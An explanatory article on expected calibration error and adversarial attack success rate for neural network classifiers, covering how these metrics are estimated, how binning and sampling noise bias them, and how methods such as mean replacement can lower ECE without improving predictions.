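# Calibration error and adversarial attack success as training targets and test metrics for deep neural networks

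## What do calibration error and attack success measure, and what does it mean to train on them?

Researchers use calibration error and attack success rate, alongside accuracy, to test trained neural networks. Calibration error is the gap between how confident a network is and how often it is right. Attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the network misclassifies after a small, deliberately chosen change. Researchers have also trained networks to score well on these measures, which makes a good score harder to interpret.

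### Classifiers, losses and regularisers

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and assigns it to one of K classes. Its last layer outputs one number per class, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits z_1, …, z_K into probabilities that add up to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + … + exp(z_K))

With three classes and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network predicts the first class. Its confidence, the probability it assigns to the predicted class, is 0.67.

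Training adjusts the network's parameters to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad its predictions are on labelled examples. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct class, averaged over examples. In the example above, the cross-entropy is 0.41 if the first class is correct and 1.41 if the second is.

A large network can fit its training examples almost perfectly, so its scores on them are a poor guide to its performance on new inputs. Researchers therefore hold some labelled data out of training, using one part (the validation set) to choose settings and another (the test set) to report results. This matters as much for calibration as for accuracy, so *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) defines calibration error separately on the training examples and on the test distribution. Papers normally report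 the test calibration error.

A regulariser is an extra term in the loss that steers training towards something besides fitting the labels:

total loss = task loss + λ × penalty

The task loss is typically cross-entropy, and λ is the weight on the penalty. With a large λ, training may lower the penalty but reduce accuracy. Training on calibration error means using an estimate of that error as the penalty. Training on attack success means computing the loss on inputs that an attack has altered, and either adding that loss as a penalty or minimising it in place of the ordinary loss. Both metrics, as papers report them, rely on counts of right and wrong answers. These counts change in jumps, so they don't provide the gradients that training needs. Researchers instead use a smooth quantity that they expect to change with the count.

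### Expected calibration error

A network is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, its predictions at that level are right a fraction p of the time. Of 100 predictions made at 80% confidence, 80 should be correct. No finite test set can check this directly, since confidence varies continuously and hardly any two predictions share exactly the same value. The standard workaround is to sort predictions into bins of similar confidence and compare averages within each bin. The result is the expected calibration error (ECE):

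ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |acc(b) − conf(b)|

Here n_b is the number of predictions in bin b, n is the total number, acc(b) is the share of the bin's predictions that are right, and conf(b) is their average confidence.

Suppose a network makes 100 predictions, 60 at confidence 0.9 and 40 at confidence 0.6. It gets 48 of the 60 right, an accuracy of 0.80, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.10. It gets 26 of the 40 right, an accuracy of 0.65, so the gap is 0.05. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the predictions gives a calibration error of 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

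The network in this example is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one. The formula takes the absolute value of each gap, so these errors don't cancel. Without bins, they would partly cancel, and the network would look better calibrated than it is, with an average confidence of 0.78 and an overall accuracy of 0.74, a difference of only 0.04.

ECE also uses only the highest probability in each prediction. In *Understanding Model Calibration*, Pavlovic (2025) describes two networks that classify an image as showing a person, an animal or no creature. Both favour "no creature" with the same confidence but divide the remaining probability differently between person and animal. ECE treats the two outputs as identical, though the difference might matter to the designer of a self-driving car.

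Papers usually report ECE alongside negative log-likelihood (NLL) and the Brier score. NLL is the statisticians' name for cross-entropy, here measured on test data. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the outcome, averaged over examples. For the probabilities 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, it is 0.18 if the first class is correct and 1.02 if the second is. NLL and the Brier score are both proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. Neither isolates calibration, because a network can also lower either score by separating likely outcomes from unlikely ones more sharply. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) sets the Brier score aside partly for this reason. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) reports it in addition to ECE because binned ECE tends to understate the true miscalibration.

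### Temperature scaling and the overconfidence of 2017

Temperature scaling, the simplest fix for a badly calibrated network, divides all the logits by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax, without changing the network. Values of T above 1 lower confidence, and values below 1 raise it. With T = 2, for example, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0, and the confidence drops from 0.67 to 0.51. The order of the classes stays the same, so the predicted class and the accuracy do too.

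Practitioners choose T by minimising NLL on held-out data, with the rest of the network frozen. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that at the best temperature, the average loss implied by the network's own probabilities equals the average loss it actually incurs. Fitting only one number leaves little room for overfitting. The procedure fails if the network makes no mistakes on the held-out set, which can happen simply because the set is too small. The best temperature is then zero, which pushes every confidence to 1.

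Guo, Pleiss and colleagues popularised the method in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017). They knew of no earlier use of it for calibration, although Mattei and Loureiro trace one to a statistical test that Cox published in 1958. Guo and colleagues compared older and newer networks on image and text data and found that the newer ones were more accurate but badly overconfident. The table gives some of their results, with ECE computed over 15 bins. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain small colour photographs in 10 and 100 classes, ImageNet contains photographs in 1,000 classes, and Reuters contains news articles in 8 categories.

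| Data | Network | Test error | ECE before | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | LeNet, 5 layers | 44.92% | 4.85% | 2.02% |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet, 110 layers | 27.83% | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet, 110 layers | 6.21% | 4.60% | 0.83% |
| ImageNet | ResNet, 152 layers | 22.31% | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Reuters | Deep averaging network | 2.97% | 0.85% | 0.91% |

The old five-layer LeNet is wrong far more often than the 110-layer ResNet, yet its confidence is much closer to its accuracy. Fitting a single parameter, which takes a fraction of a second, removes most of the ResNet's calibration error. It does not help on the Reuters dataset, where there was little calibration error to correct.

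Guo and colleagues found that miscalibration grew with depth and width and shrank with stronger weight decay (a penalty on large parameters), though they did not claim to have established the cause. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it keeps lowering its training NLL by becoming more confident. On CIFAR-100, the test NLL got worse late in training while the test error fell from 29% to 27%.

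Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that some more recent image classifiers are underconfident, rather than overconfident, on ordinary test images. Temperature scaling cut ECE from 0.094 to 0.016 for ConvNeXt, one of these classifiers, and from 0.038 to 0.021 for the older Vision Transformer. The improvement depended on the test images resembling the data used to fit the temperature. On the most heavily corrupted images, temperature scaling raised the ECE of EVA, another recent network, by 0.034.

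### Attack success and robust accuracy

An adversarial attack searches for a small change to an input that makes the classifier wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change the attack may make, as measured by a chosen norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 norm, the square root of the summed squared changes may not exceed ε. Two of the CIFAR-10 defences compared in *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu et al., 2019) assume an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, or eight steps on the 256-level brightness scale of an ordinary image file.

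When the network's parameters are known, many attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the direction of pixel changes that raises the loss fastest. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one step in that direction. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and moves the image back within the budget whenever a step takes it outside.

The attack success rate is the share of correctly classified inputs that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of all test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give the conversion between them:

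robust accuracy = clean accuracy × (1 − attack success rate)

Clean accuracy is accuracy without any attack. If a network classifies 900 of 1,000 test images correctly, its clean accuracy is 90%. An attack with a 40% success rate makes it misclassify 360 of those 900 images and leaves 540 correct, so the network's robust accuracy is 54%.

Attack success and robust accuracy can rank networks differently. A second network with 60% clean accuracy and a 20% attack success rate has a robust accuracy of 48%. Both its attack success rate and its robust accuracy are lower than the first network's, so it looks stronger on the first measure and weaker on the second. *RobustBlack* (2024) uses attack success so that differences in clean accuracy do not affect the comparison. The choice between the measures depends on whether the reader wants to know how much damage the attack does or how often the attacked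 system is right.

Some papers divide by all inputs, so the reader has to check which denominator a paper uses. Dong and colleagues divide by the correctly classified inputs when the attacker wants any error, but by all inputs when the attacker wants one particular wrong class. *Regularizing Neural Networks via Adversarial Model Perturbation* (Zheng, Zhang and Mao, 2020) reports the error rate under attack over the whole test set, including images the network misclassified before the attack. In the example above, the attack succeeds on 40% of the correctly classified images. Dividing the 360 flips by all 1,000 images gives 36%, and counting every error after the attack gives 46%. The three figures agree only when clean accuracy is 100%.

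An attack success rate also means little without the attack and budget that produced it. Dong and colleagues ran 15 attacks against 16 classifiers and found that which of two defences was more robust could depend on the budget or the number of attack steps. They recommend plotting accuracy against the budget rather than reporting it at a single budget. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues instead fix the success rate at 90% and report the smallest distortion that achieves it.

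Even a full curve shows only the errors that the chosen attack could find. An input is robust if no change within the budget causes an error, but checking every possible change is generally infeasible. As *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) points out, measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy.

### When the metric becomes the target

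ECE estimates how well calibrated a network is on the inputs it will meet, and attack success rate estimates how well it resists every change within the budget. Training on either metric rewards the network for lowering the estimate, whether or not the underlying property improves. The central question is when the property improves too, and whether the same metric can still show this after training.

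The overconfidence reported in 2017 is a mild case of training improving a metric without improving the property it is meant to measure. Cross-entropy is a proper scoring rule, so minimising it should favour true probabilities, yet it kept falling on the networks' training examples after it had begun to rise on test data. Testing on held-out data reveals that failure, and temperature scaling largely corrects it. But held-out data do not remove a flaw in the metric itself, because the flaw affects the test score too.

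The flaws in measured calibration error come from sampling and binning. In the worked example, the lower bin had a gap of 0.05 on 40 predictions, but a perfectly calibrated network would show a gap at least that large in more than half of samples that size. Binning can also hide real errors, because overconfident and underconfident predictions in the same bin cancel, just as the two bins' errors did in the overall average.

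For robustness, the measurement is flawed when the attack is weak. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) describes the reported figure as a surrogate for the true worst-case loss and warns that networks may improve the surrogate without improving the true loss. In the tests by Zheng and colleagues, this happened even without training against the attack. They compared a plain network with one trained by MixUp, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Under one-step FGSM, the MixUp network had an error rate of 19.95%, against 23.41% for the plain network. Under ten steps of PGD with the same perturbation budget, its error rate was 75.75%, against 45.17%. Testing with FGSM alone would have made MixUp appear to improve robustness.

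## How accurately can calibration error be measured?

The ECE formula averages over a finite set of test predictions, but calibration concerns every prediction that the network could make. The quantity researchers want is the average, over all inputs, of

|P(correct | confidence = c) − c|

ECE relies on bins because no finite test set gives the accuracy at each exact confidence c. Without bins, almost every prediction would be compared only with its own outcome, so its "accuracy" would be 1 or 0. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) gives an example in which the true probabilities of a series of events are scattered between 1/3 and 2/3. A forecaster who reports each true probability exactly still gets an unbinned ECE of at least 1/3.

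Binning avoids this, but chance variation in small bins pushes the measured error up, and averaging within wide bins pushes it down.

### The noise floor

Take a perfectly calibrated network and a bin of n predictions, each with probability p of being right. The number of right answers follows a binomial distribution, so the bin's measured accuracy has mean p and standard deviation sqrt(p(1 − p)/n). ECE uses the absolute gap, so chance deviations in either direction count as error. For a roughly normal quantity, the average absolute deviation is sqrt(2/π), or about 0.8, standard deviations. This gives

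expected gap ≈ 0.8 × sqrt(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose a perfectly calibrated network has probability p = 0.8 of being correct on each prediction in every bin. With 1,000 test inputs spread evenly over 10 bins, each bin holds 100 predictions. The standard deviation of a bin's measured accuracy is then 0.04, and the expected absolute gap between its accuracy and confidence is 0.032. The network's ECE therefore averages about 3%, although its true calibration error is zero.

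For N inputs spread evenly over B bins, the floor is 0.8 × sqrt(p(1 − p) × B/N). Four times as many test inputs halve it, and four times as many bins double it. For p = 0.8, the formula gives these values:

| Test inputs | 10 bins | 15 bins | 100 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.2% | 3.9% | 10.1% |
| 10,000 | 1.0% | 1.2% | 3.2% |
| 50,000 | 0.5% | 0.6% | 1.4% |

The floor is lower when accuracy is close to 100% or when most predictions fall into a few bins. Both are common with image classifiers, so the table overstates the floor for many of them.

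Some published scores are already close to what a perfectly calibrated network would get. *VOLTA* (Ray and Srivastava, 2026) reports an ECE of 0.010 for its method on the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 0.044 to 0.102 for the other methods tested. Because of sampling noise, a perfectly calibrated network with the same 86% accuracy would have an average ECE of about 0.009 over 10 evenly filled bins. Noise is unlikely to explain the method's lead over the others, but if a later method scored 0.008, it would be hard to tell whether the improvement came from better calibration or chance.

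Noise inflates the measured error more when the true error is small. If the noise in a bin has a standard deviation of 0.04, a true gap of 0.10 produces an average measured gap of 0.10, because the noise rarely reverses the gap's sign. A true gap of 0.02 produces an average of 0.036, which is barely more than the 0.032 that a perfectly calibrated network would produce. ECE on a small test set can therefore identify a badly calibrated network, but it is poor at distinguishing a well-calibrated network from a very well-calibrated one.

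Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, measured this bias by simulation. They fitted smooth curves to the confidences and accuracies of ten image classifiers and drew artificial test sets from the curves. The curves determined the true calibration error, so they could compare each estimate with it. They squared the gaps instead of taking absolute values, but the bias followed the same pattern and was largest for perfectly calibrated networks. In a further simulation, they needed more than 10,000 samples to detect a true error of 2%. With fewer than 500, they could reliably detect only errors above 10%.

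### Errors that cancel inside a bin

Using fewer bins lowers the noise floor, but it lets overconfident and underconfident predictions offset each other. In an extreme case from *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning*, a two-class network makes 450 predictions at confidence 0.52, all wrong, and 550 at confidence 0.58, all correct. With ten bins of equal width, all 1,000 predictions fall into the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where the average confidence is 0.553 and the accuracy is 0.55. The ECE is 0.003. A bin boundary at 0.55 would separate the two groups and raise the ECE to 0.465.

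*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) proved that, sampling noise aside, binning can lower the measured calibration error but not raise it. It also proved that for any set of bins, there are data on which the binned error is zero and the true error is at least 0.49.

Kumar and colleagues also found the effect on real data. They recalibrated an ImageNet classifier with Platt scaling, which is like temperature scaling but fits an offset as well as a scale, and measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins, but finer bins showed that it was at least twice that. Using more bins also increases the error measured from noise alone, so an increase is evidence of hidden error only if it is larger than noise would produce. They report that the increase was statistically significant.

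No single number of bins avoids both problems. In simulations by Roelofs and colleagues, the best number of bins grew with the sample size. It also depends on the network's true calibration curve, which the researcher doesn't know.

### Better binned estimates

One simple improvement is to change the bin boundaries. Most papers use equal-width bins, such as 0.8 to 0.9 and 0.9 to 1. Modern classifiers are usually very confident, so one or two bins hold most of the predictions and the rest hold too few for a stable estimate of accuracy. Equal-mass bins each hold the same number of predictions, so they are narrow where predictions are dense. Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave less biased estimates of calibration error on all three image datasets they studied.

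Equal-mass bins also make the result less sensitive to the number of bins. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* ranked recalibration methods with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones, the average agreement between rankings was 0.59 for equal-mass bins and 0.37 for equal-width bins. But equal-mass bins can become very wide where predictions are sparse, and errors within a wide bin can cancel.

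Another repair subtracts the expected noise. It is easiest for the squared version of the error, which averages (acc(b) − conf(b))² over the bins. In a bin of n_b predictions with true accuracy p, chance adds p(1 − p)/n_b to the expected squared gap. The debiased estimator, which Kumar and colleagues took from meteorology, estimates that amount from the bin's measured accuracy and removes it:

Σ_b (n_b/n) × [(acc(b) − conf(b))² − acc(b)(1 − acc(b))/(n_b − 1)]

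In the earlier example, with 100 predictions per bin and p = 0.8, noise adds 0.0016 to each squared gap and the correction removes about the same amount, so the estimate for a perfectly calibrated network averages close to zero. Kumar and colleagues proved that, with this correction, the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy grows with the square root of the number of bins rather than in proportion to the number of bins. They also offer a correction for ECE, which uses absolute gaps instead of squared ones. That correction worked in their experiments but has no such guarantee. Neither correction reveals errors that cancel inside a bin.

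Roelofs and colleagues proposed ECE-sweep, a method for choosing the number of bins. It starts with two equal-mass bins and adds more as long as accuracy rises from each bin to the next. When a more confident bin is less accurate than the one below it, the method treats the reversal as noise and keeps the previous number of bins. In simulations modelled on real networks, ECE-sweep had the lowest bias of the estimators they compared, but the debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated networks.

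ECE-sweep assumes that true accuracy rises with confidence. Roelofs and colleagues justify this assumption for networks trained with cross-entropy and similar losses, but acknowledge that training on a different kind of criterion could violate it. Anyone using the method on a network trained with a calibration loss should check the assumption first.

### Small changes in confidence, large changes in ECE

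Even with unlimited data, exact calibration error would remain problematic because it is "very discontinuous" (*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, 2025). *How Flawed Is ECE?* (Chidambaram, McSwiggen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two equally common inputs, one always in class 0 and the other always in class 1. A network that gives class 1 a probability of 0.5 on both inputs is perfectly calibrated, because class 1 occurs half the time.

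Suppose the predicted probability of class 1 falls from 0.5 to 0.499 on the class 0 input and rises from 0.5 to 0.501 on the class 1 input. Class 1 now never occurs when the network predicts 0.499 and always occurs when it predicts 0.501. The ECE jumps from 0 to 0.499, although each prediction has moved by only 0.001, toward the correct label.

Chidambaram and colleagues show that if there are finitely many possible inputs, such jumps happen only where a network gives exactly the same probability to different inputs. With continuous inputs, they can happen even if each probability is shared by only a vanishingly small fraction of the inputs. Binned ECE also jumps when a confidence crosses a bin boundary.

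*A Unifying Theory of Distance from Calibration* (2022) replaces ECE with the smallest average change to the predictions that would make them perfectly calibrated. In the two-input example, moving both probabilities back to 0.5 achieves perfect calibration, so this distance is at most 0.001. Exact ECE is never smaller than the distance, so a low exact ECE guarantees that a network is close to perfect calibration. However, a network that is close to perfect calibration can still have a high exact ECE.

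The distance is slow to compute because the best known algorithm takes time that grows slightly faster than the square of the number of predictions. Hartline and colleagues found a much faster approximation that uses only two bins. Their method places a boundary between 0 and 1 and sums confidence minus outcome on each side. It then adds the absolute values of the two sums, divides by the number of predictions, and averages the result over every possible position of the boundary. The final value is always within a factor of three of a computable version of the distance. In the two-input example, only boundaries between 0.499 and 0.501 separate the inputs, and these make up 0.2% of all positions, so the measure is about 0.001.

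Other fixes smooth the estimate. A kernel estimator estimates the accuracy at a given confidence by averaging over nearby predictions, giving less weight to those further away. The researcher chooses a bandwidth, which sets how quickly the weights fall, instead of a number of bins. Smooth ECE, which Błasiok and Nakkiran introduced in 2023, smooths the differences between outcomes and confidences in a similar way. Logit-smoothed ECE, by Chidambaram and colleagues, adds random noise to the network's logits before computing the error. In the two-input example, the noise spreads 0.499 and 0.501 into overlapping ranges. Accuracy at any confidence in the overlap stays near one half, so the jump disappears.

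Smoothing doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Roelofs and colleagues found that one kernel estimator had the lowest bias of all for perfectly calibrated networks but by far the highest under realistic conditions. They suspect its bandwidth rule suited the simpler simulated data its designers had tested it on.

The discontinuity may matter little for ordinary networks. Chidambaram and colleagues compared binned and logit-smoothed ECE on pre-trained CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet classifiers and got nearly identical results. They suggest that noise in the data and in training keeps networks away from the points where ECE jumps. *Calibration without labels in multiple testing* (2026) compared smoothed and binned versions of a reliability diagram, a plot of accuracy against confidence, and found that they mostly agreed. Neither comparison shows what happens when training lowers ECE directly,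 which could push a network towards the points where ECE jumps.

### When the estimator changes the ranking

Errors in the estimate matter most when they change which method looks best. In *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, Chidambaram and Ge (2024) recalibrated a vision transformer on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on another 40,000. They tried temperature scaling, histogram binning, which replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed in its bin on held-out data, and isotonic regression, which fits a rising step function from confidence to accuracy. They scored the results with ECE, smooth ECE and adaptive calibration error (ACE), which uses equal-mass bins. All values are percentages.

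| Recalibration | ECE | ACE | Smooth ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.42 | 9.44 | 9.44 |
| Temperature scaling | 2.59 | 5.46 | 2.60 |
| Histogram binning | 5.06 | 11.97 | 4.03 |
| Isotonic regression | 4.53 | 8.13 | 4.48 |

Histogram binning nearly halves the network's calibration error when measured by ECE but increases it when measured by ACE. It leaves a higher error than isotonic regression on ECE but a lower one on smooth ECE. Temperature scaling leaves the lowest error on all three measures, and it reduces the network's error by 73% on ECE and 42% on ACE.

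The ranking of recalibration methods can depend on how calibration error is computed. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* ranked eight methods on CIFAR-10 under 32 variants of calibration error. With standard ECE, temperature scaling came first and isotonic regression fifth. Changing only the bins, from equal-width to equal-mass, moved temperature scaling to fifth and isotonic regression to second. The ranks don't show how far apart the methods were, so some of these changes may come from near-ties.

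Roelofs and colleagues tested whether the estimator leads to the right choice of recalibration method. For each of their ten networks, they used the fitted curves to find the best of three methods. That method had the lowest standard ECE for three networks, about as many as random guessing would get right, and the lowest ECE-sweep for seven. The fitted curves themselves only approximate the truth.

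A method can also look good because it was fitted to something close to the test metric. In another experiment, *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* chose the temperature by minimising different versions of calibration error and then measured ECE on ImageNet. The average ECE was 0.021 when the fitted version pooled all classes, as ECE does, and 0.059 when it treated each class separately. The paper concludes that a low ECE mostly reflects fitting to a metric similar to ECE.

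*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) counts 82 major metrics for classifiers and object detectors. Recent comparisons often report several. For example, *h-calibration* (2025) compares a new recalibration method with 20 earlier ones on 15 tasks, using ten measures of top-class calibration and one that treats each class separately. The new method has the best average on every measure, but the runner-up varies. Chidambaram and Ge advise reporting a proper scoring rule alongside any calibration metric, partly because a network can reach a very low ECE with confidences that carry almost no information.

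### What ECE leaves untested

All the estimates so far concern top-class calibration, because ECE uses only the probability of the predicted class. Class-wise calibration covers the probability of every class. Among inputs where the network gives class k a probability of 0.1, class k should be correct 10% of the time, whether or not the network predicted it. Full calibration covers the whole list of probabilities together. Among inputs where the network gives three classes the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, those classes should be correct 60%, 30% and 10% of the time.

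Suppose a network always outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for three classes that occur 60%, 10% and 30% of the time. Its ECE is zero, although it gives the second class three times its true probability and the third class only a third of its true probability.

Class-wise calibration can in turn miss errors in the full list of class probabilities. Suppose a network outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on half of its inputs and 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3 on the other half. If the first class is correct for 70% of the inputs in one half and 50% in the other, its probability of 0.6 matches the overall average but is off by 10 percentage points in each half. With enough different outputs, errors can cancel like this for every class at once.

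*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* proposes static calibration error for the class-wise case. This metric computes a binned error for each class's probabilities, including those of classes the network did not predict, and averages the errors over the classes. For the network that always outputs 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the three gaps are 0, 0.2 and 0.2, and the average is 0.13. In a task with many classes, most of these probabilities are close to zero and dominate the average, so the paper also considers versions that ignore probabilities below a threshold such as 0.01.

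Computing calibration error separately for each class can also reverse a ranking of methods. The same paper compared ordinary histogram binning with a version that fits separate bins for each class. It scored both with ECE and with a class-conditional ECE, which computes the error for each class and then averages the results.

| Data | Measure | Untreated | Histogram binning | Class-by-class histogram binning |
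|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ECE | 0.024 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| CIFAR-10 | Class-conditional ECE | 0.030 | 0.021 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet | ECE | 0.067 | 0.015 | 0.083 |
| ImageNet | Class-conditional ECE | 0.224 | 0.181 | 0.156 |

On ImageNet, the class-by-class version has a worse ECE than no treatment but the best class-conditional ECE of the three. The ImageNet figures need caution because the usual evaluation set of 50,000 images has only 50 per class. If those 50 predictions were spread evenly over 10 bins, each bin would hold 5, and the noise-floor formula would give an expected gap of about 0.14 at p = 0.8. Real predictions are less evenly spread, which lowers the floor, but noise could still account for much of the class-conditional error. CIFAR-10 has far more images per class, but the two versions differ there by only 0.002 in class-conditional ECE.

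Full calibration is even harder to measure. The number of possible probability lists grows so quickly with the number of classes that few test inputs receive similar ones, which leaves too little data to estimate how often each class occurs when the network gives a particular list. Chidambaram and Ge proved that, for squared error and a broader family of related measures, the top-class error can't exceed the full error. A top-class error well above the noise floor therefore shows that a network's full probabilities are miscalibrated, but a low one can't show that they are calibrated.

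## Can calibration error be lowered without better predictions?

A network can have a calibration error close to zero even if its confidences carry no information about which predictions are wrong. Chidambaram and Ge show this with a procedure they call mean replacement recalibration, which keeps the network's predicted classes but sets the confidence of every prediction to the network's accuracy on held-out data.

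### Mean replacement recalibration

Suppose a network classifies 85% of held-out images correctly. Mean replacement sets its confidence to 0.85 on every image, clear or blurred, and Chidambaram and Ge split the remaining 0.15 equally among the other classes. The network is right on about 85% of new images, so its confidence matches its accuracy and its ECE is close to zero.

They applied the procedure to the vision transformer from their comparison of calibration estimators, again using 10,000 ImageNet images for recalibration and 40,000 for testing. All values except accuracy are multiplied by 100.

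| Recalibration | Accuracy | ECE | NLL | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.14% | 9.42 | 65.35 | 22.73 |
| Temperature scaling | 85.14% | 2.59 | 56.83 | 21.95 |
| Mean replacement | 85.14% | 0.18 | 144.66 | 27.51 |

Mean replacement, which gives every prediction the held-out accuracy as its confidence, leaves accuracy unchanged and lowers ECE to 0.18 percentage points, a fourteenth of its value after temperature scaling. The drop in ECE does not reflect better predictions, and a better estimator of calibration error would not correct it. Adaptive calibration error and smooth ECE are also 0.18, because with a single confidence value every estimator reduces to the gap between test accuracy and held-out accuracy. Two random samples of these sizes would differ in accuracy by about 0.3 percentage points on average, so a gap of 0.18 is no more than sampling noise.

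Neither accuracy nor ECE measures whether a network is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Mean replacement makes all of a network's confidences the same, so a hospital could not use them to decide which cases to send to a doctor. Reporting accuracy does reveal a cruder method, which gives every class its overall frequency on every input. On ImageNet, this method assigns a probability of 0.001 to each of the 1,000 classes, which is perfectly calibrated but has an accuracy of 0.1%. Mean replacement does not lower accuracy, because it leaves the predicted classes unchanged.

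NLL more than doubles, and a short calculation reproduces the reported figure. A correct prediction has a loss of −ln 0.8514, or 0.161. When the prediction is wrong, the remaining probability of 0.1486 is split equally among 999 classes, so the correct class gets about 0.00015 and the loss is 8.81. The average loss is 0.8514 × 0.161 + 0.1486 × 8.81 = 1.45.

Most of that increase in NLL comes from spreading the leftover probability evenly over 999 classes, rather than from the constant confidence. The even spread contributes 0.1486 × ln 999 = 1.03, which is more than the untreated network's total NLL of 0.65. A version of mean replacement that kept the other classes' relative probabilities would raise NLL by much less and be harder to spot. Chidambaram and Ge mention that such refinements are possible but do not test one.

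They repeated the experiment with three other ImageNet networks and with one network each on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. In every case, mean replacement gave the lowest ECE of all methods, between 0.07 and 0.34, but raised both NLL and the Brier score. NLL rose least on CIFAR-10 (from 29.21 to 38.52), where only nine other classes share the leftover probability.

When a paper reports only accuracy and calibration error, readers cannot rule out that calibration error fell without better predictions. Chidambaram and Ge name several influential papers that report only these two metrics, including the 2019 study that introduced MixUp as a way to improve calibration. They do not dispute the findings, many of which later work has confirmed.

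AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, would also detect mean replacement. Applied to confidence, it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. After mean replacement, every pair is a tie, so AUROC is 0.5, the value for random guessing.

AUROC has the opposite weakness to ECE, because it depends only on the order of the predictions. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Dividing all the model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUROC at 0.91, but doctors who followed the new probabilities would advise even women at extremely high risk against advanced surgery.

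### What a proper scoring rule adds

A proper scoring rule such as the Brier score covers both calibration and informativeness. The split is easiest to see for a yes-or-no outcome y, which is 1 or 0. Let r be the reported probability, c the share of outcomes that are 1 among inputs with that report, and m the overall share of outcomes that are 1. Then

average (r − y)² = m(1 − m) − average (c − m)² + average (r − c)²

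The first term depends only on the data, so it is the same for every network. The second, informativeness, is large when the reports separate inputs with high and low rates of y = 1. The third is a squared calibration error. Murphy published a decomposition of this kind in 1973, and Chidambaram and Ge prove a general version that also covers NLL.

Suppose half of a network's predictions are on easy images and half are on hard ones. It is right on 90% of the easy images and 50% of the hard ones, so its overall accuracy is 70%. Let y be 1 when a prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. The table compares three ways of assigning confidence to these predictions.

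| Confidence on easy and hard images | ECE | Squared calibration error | Informativeness | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 and 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.170 |
| 0.98 and 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.008 | 0.04 | 0.178 |
| 0.70 and 0.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.210 |

The second network is overconfident on both kinds of image, but its confidence still differs between them. The third network gives both kinds the same confidence, yet it ties for the best ECE. Its Brier score is the worst of the three because its uninformative confidence adds 0.04, five times what overconfidence adds to the second network's score.

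The same split explains the ImageNet results. Temperature scaling never turns two different lists of probabilities into the same list, so it loses no information, and its entire improvement in NLL and Brier score comes from better calibration. Mean replacement gives the same list to every image with the same predicted class. This discards information, which worsens the scores by more than the better calibration improves them. Chidambaram and Ge also prove that a fully calibrated network's expected score is never worse than that of a network that always reports the class frequencies.

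The example scores only whether the prediction is right. Chidambaram and Ge warn against reporting only that score for a network with many classes. A network that spreads its probability almost evenly over 1,000 classes, with slightly more on a wrong class each time, has a confidence of about 0.001 and is never right. Its Brier score is about 0.000001 when only the correctness of the prediction is scored, but about 1 over all 1,000 classes.

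Calibration error can also rise while predictions improve. Hartline and colleagues describe a series of outcomes that alternates between 0 and 1. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 is calibrated, and so is one who predicts every outcome correctly with certainty. A forecaster halfway between them reports 0.25 before each 0 and 0.75 before each 1, and has an ECE of 0.25. The Brier score improves from 0.25 for the constant forecast to 0.0625 for the halfway forecast and 0 for the perfect one. Training that lowered calibration error alone would therefore not push a network away from the constant forecast.

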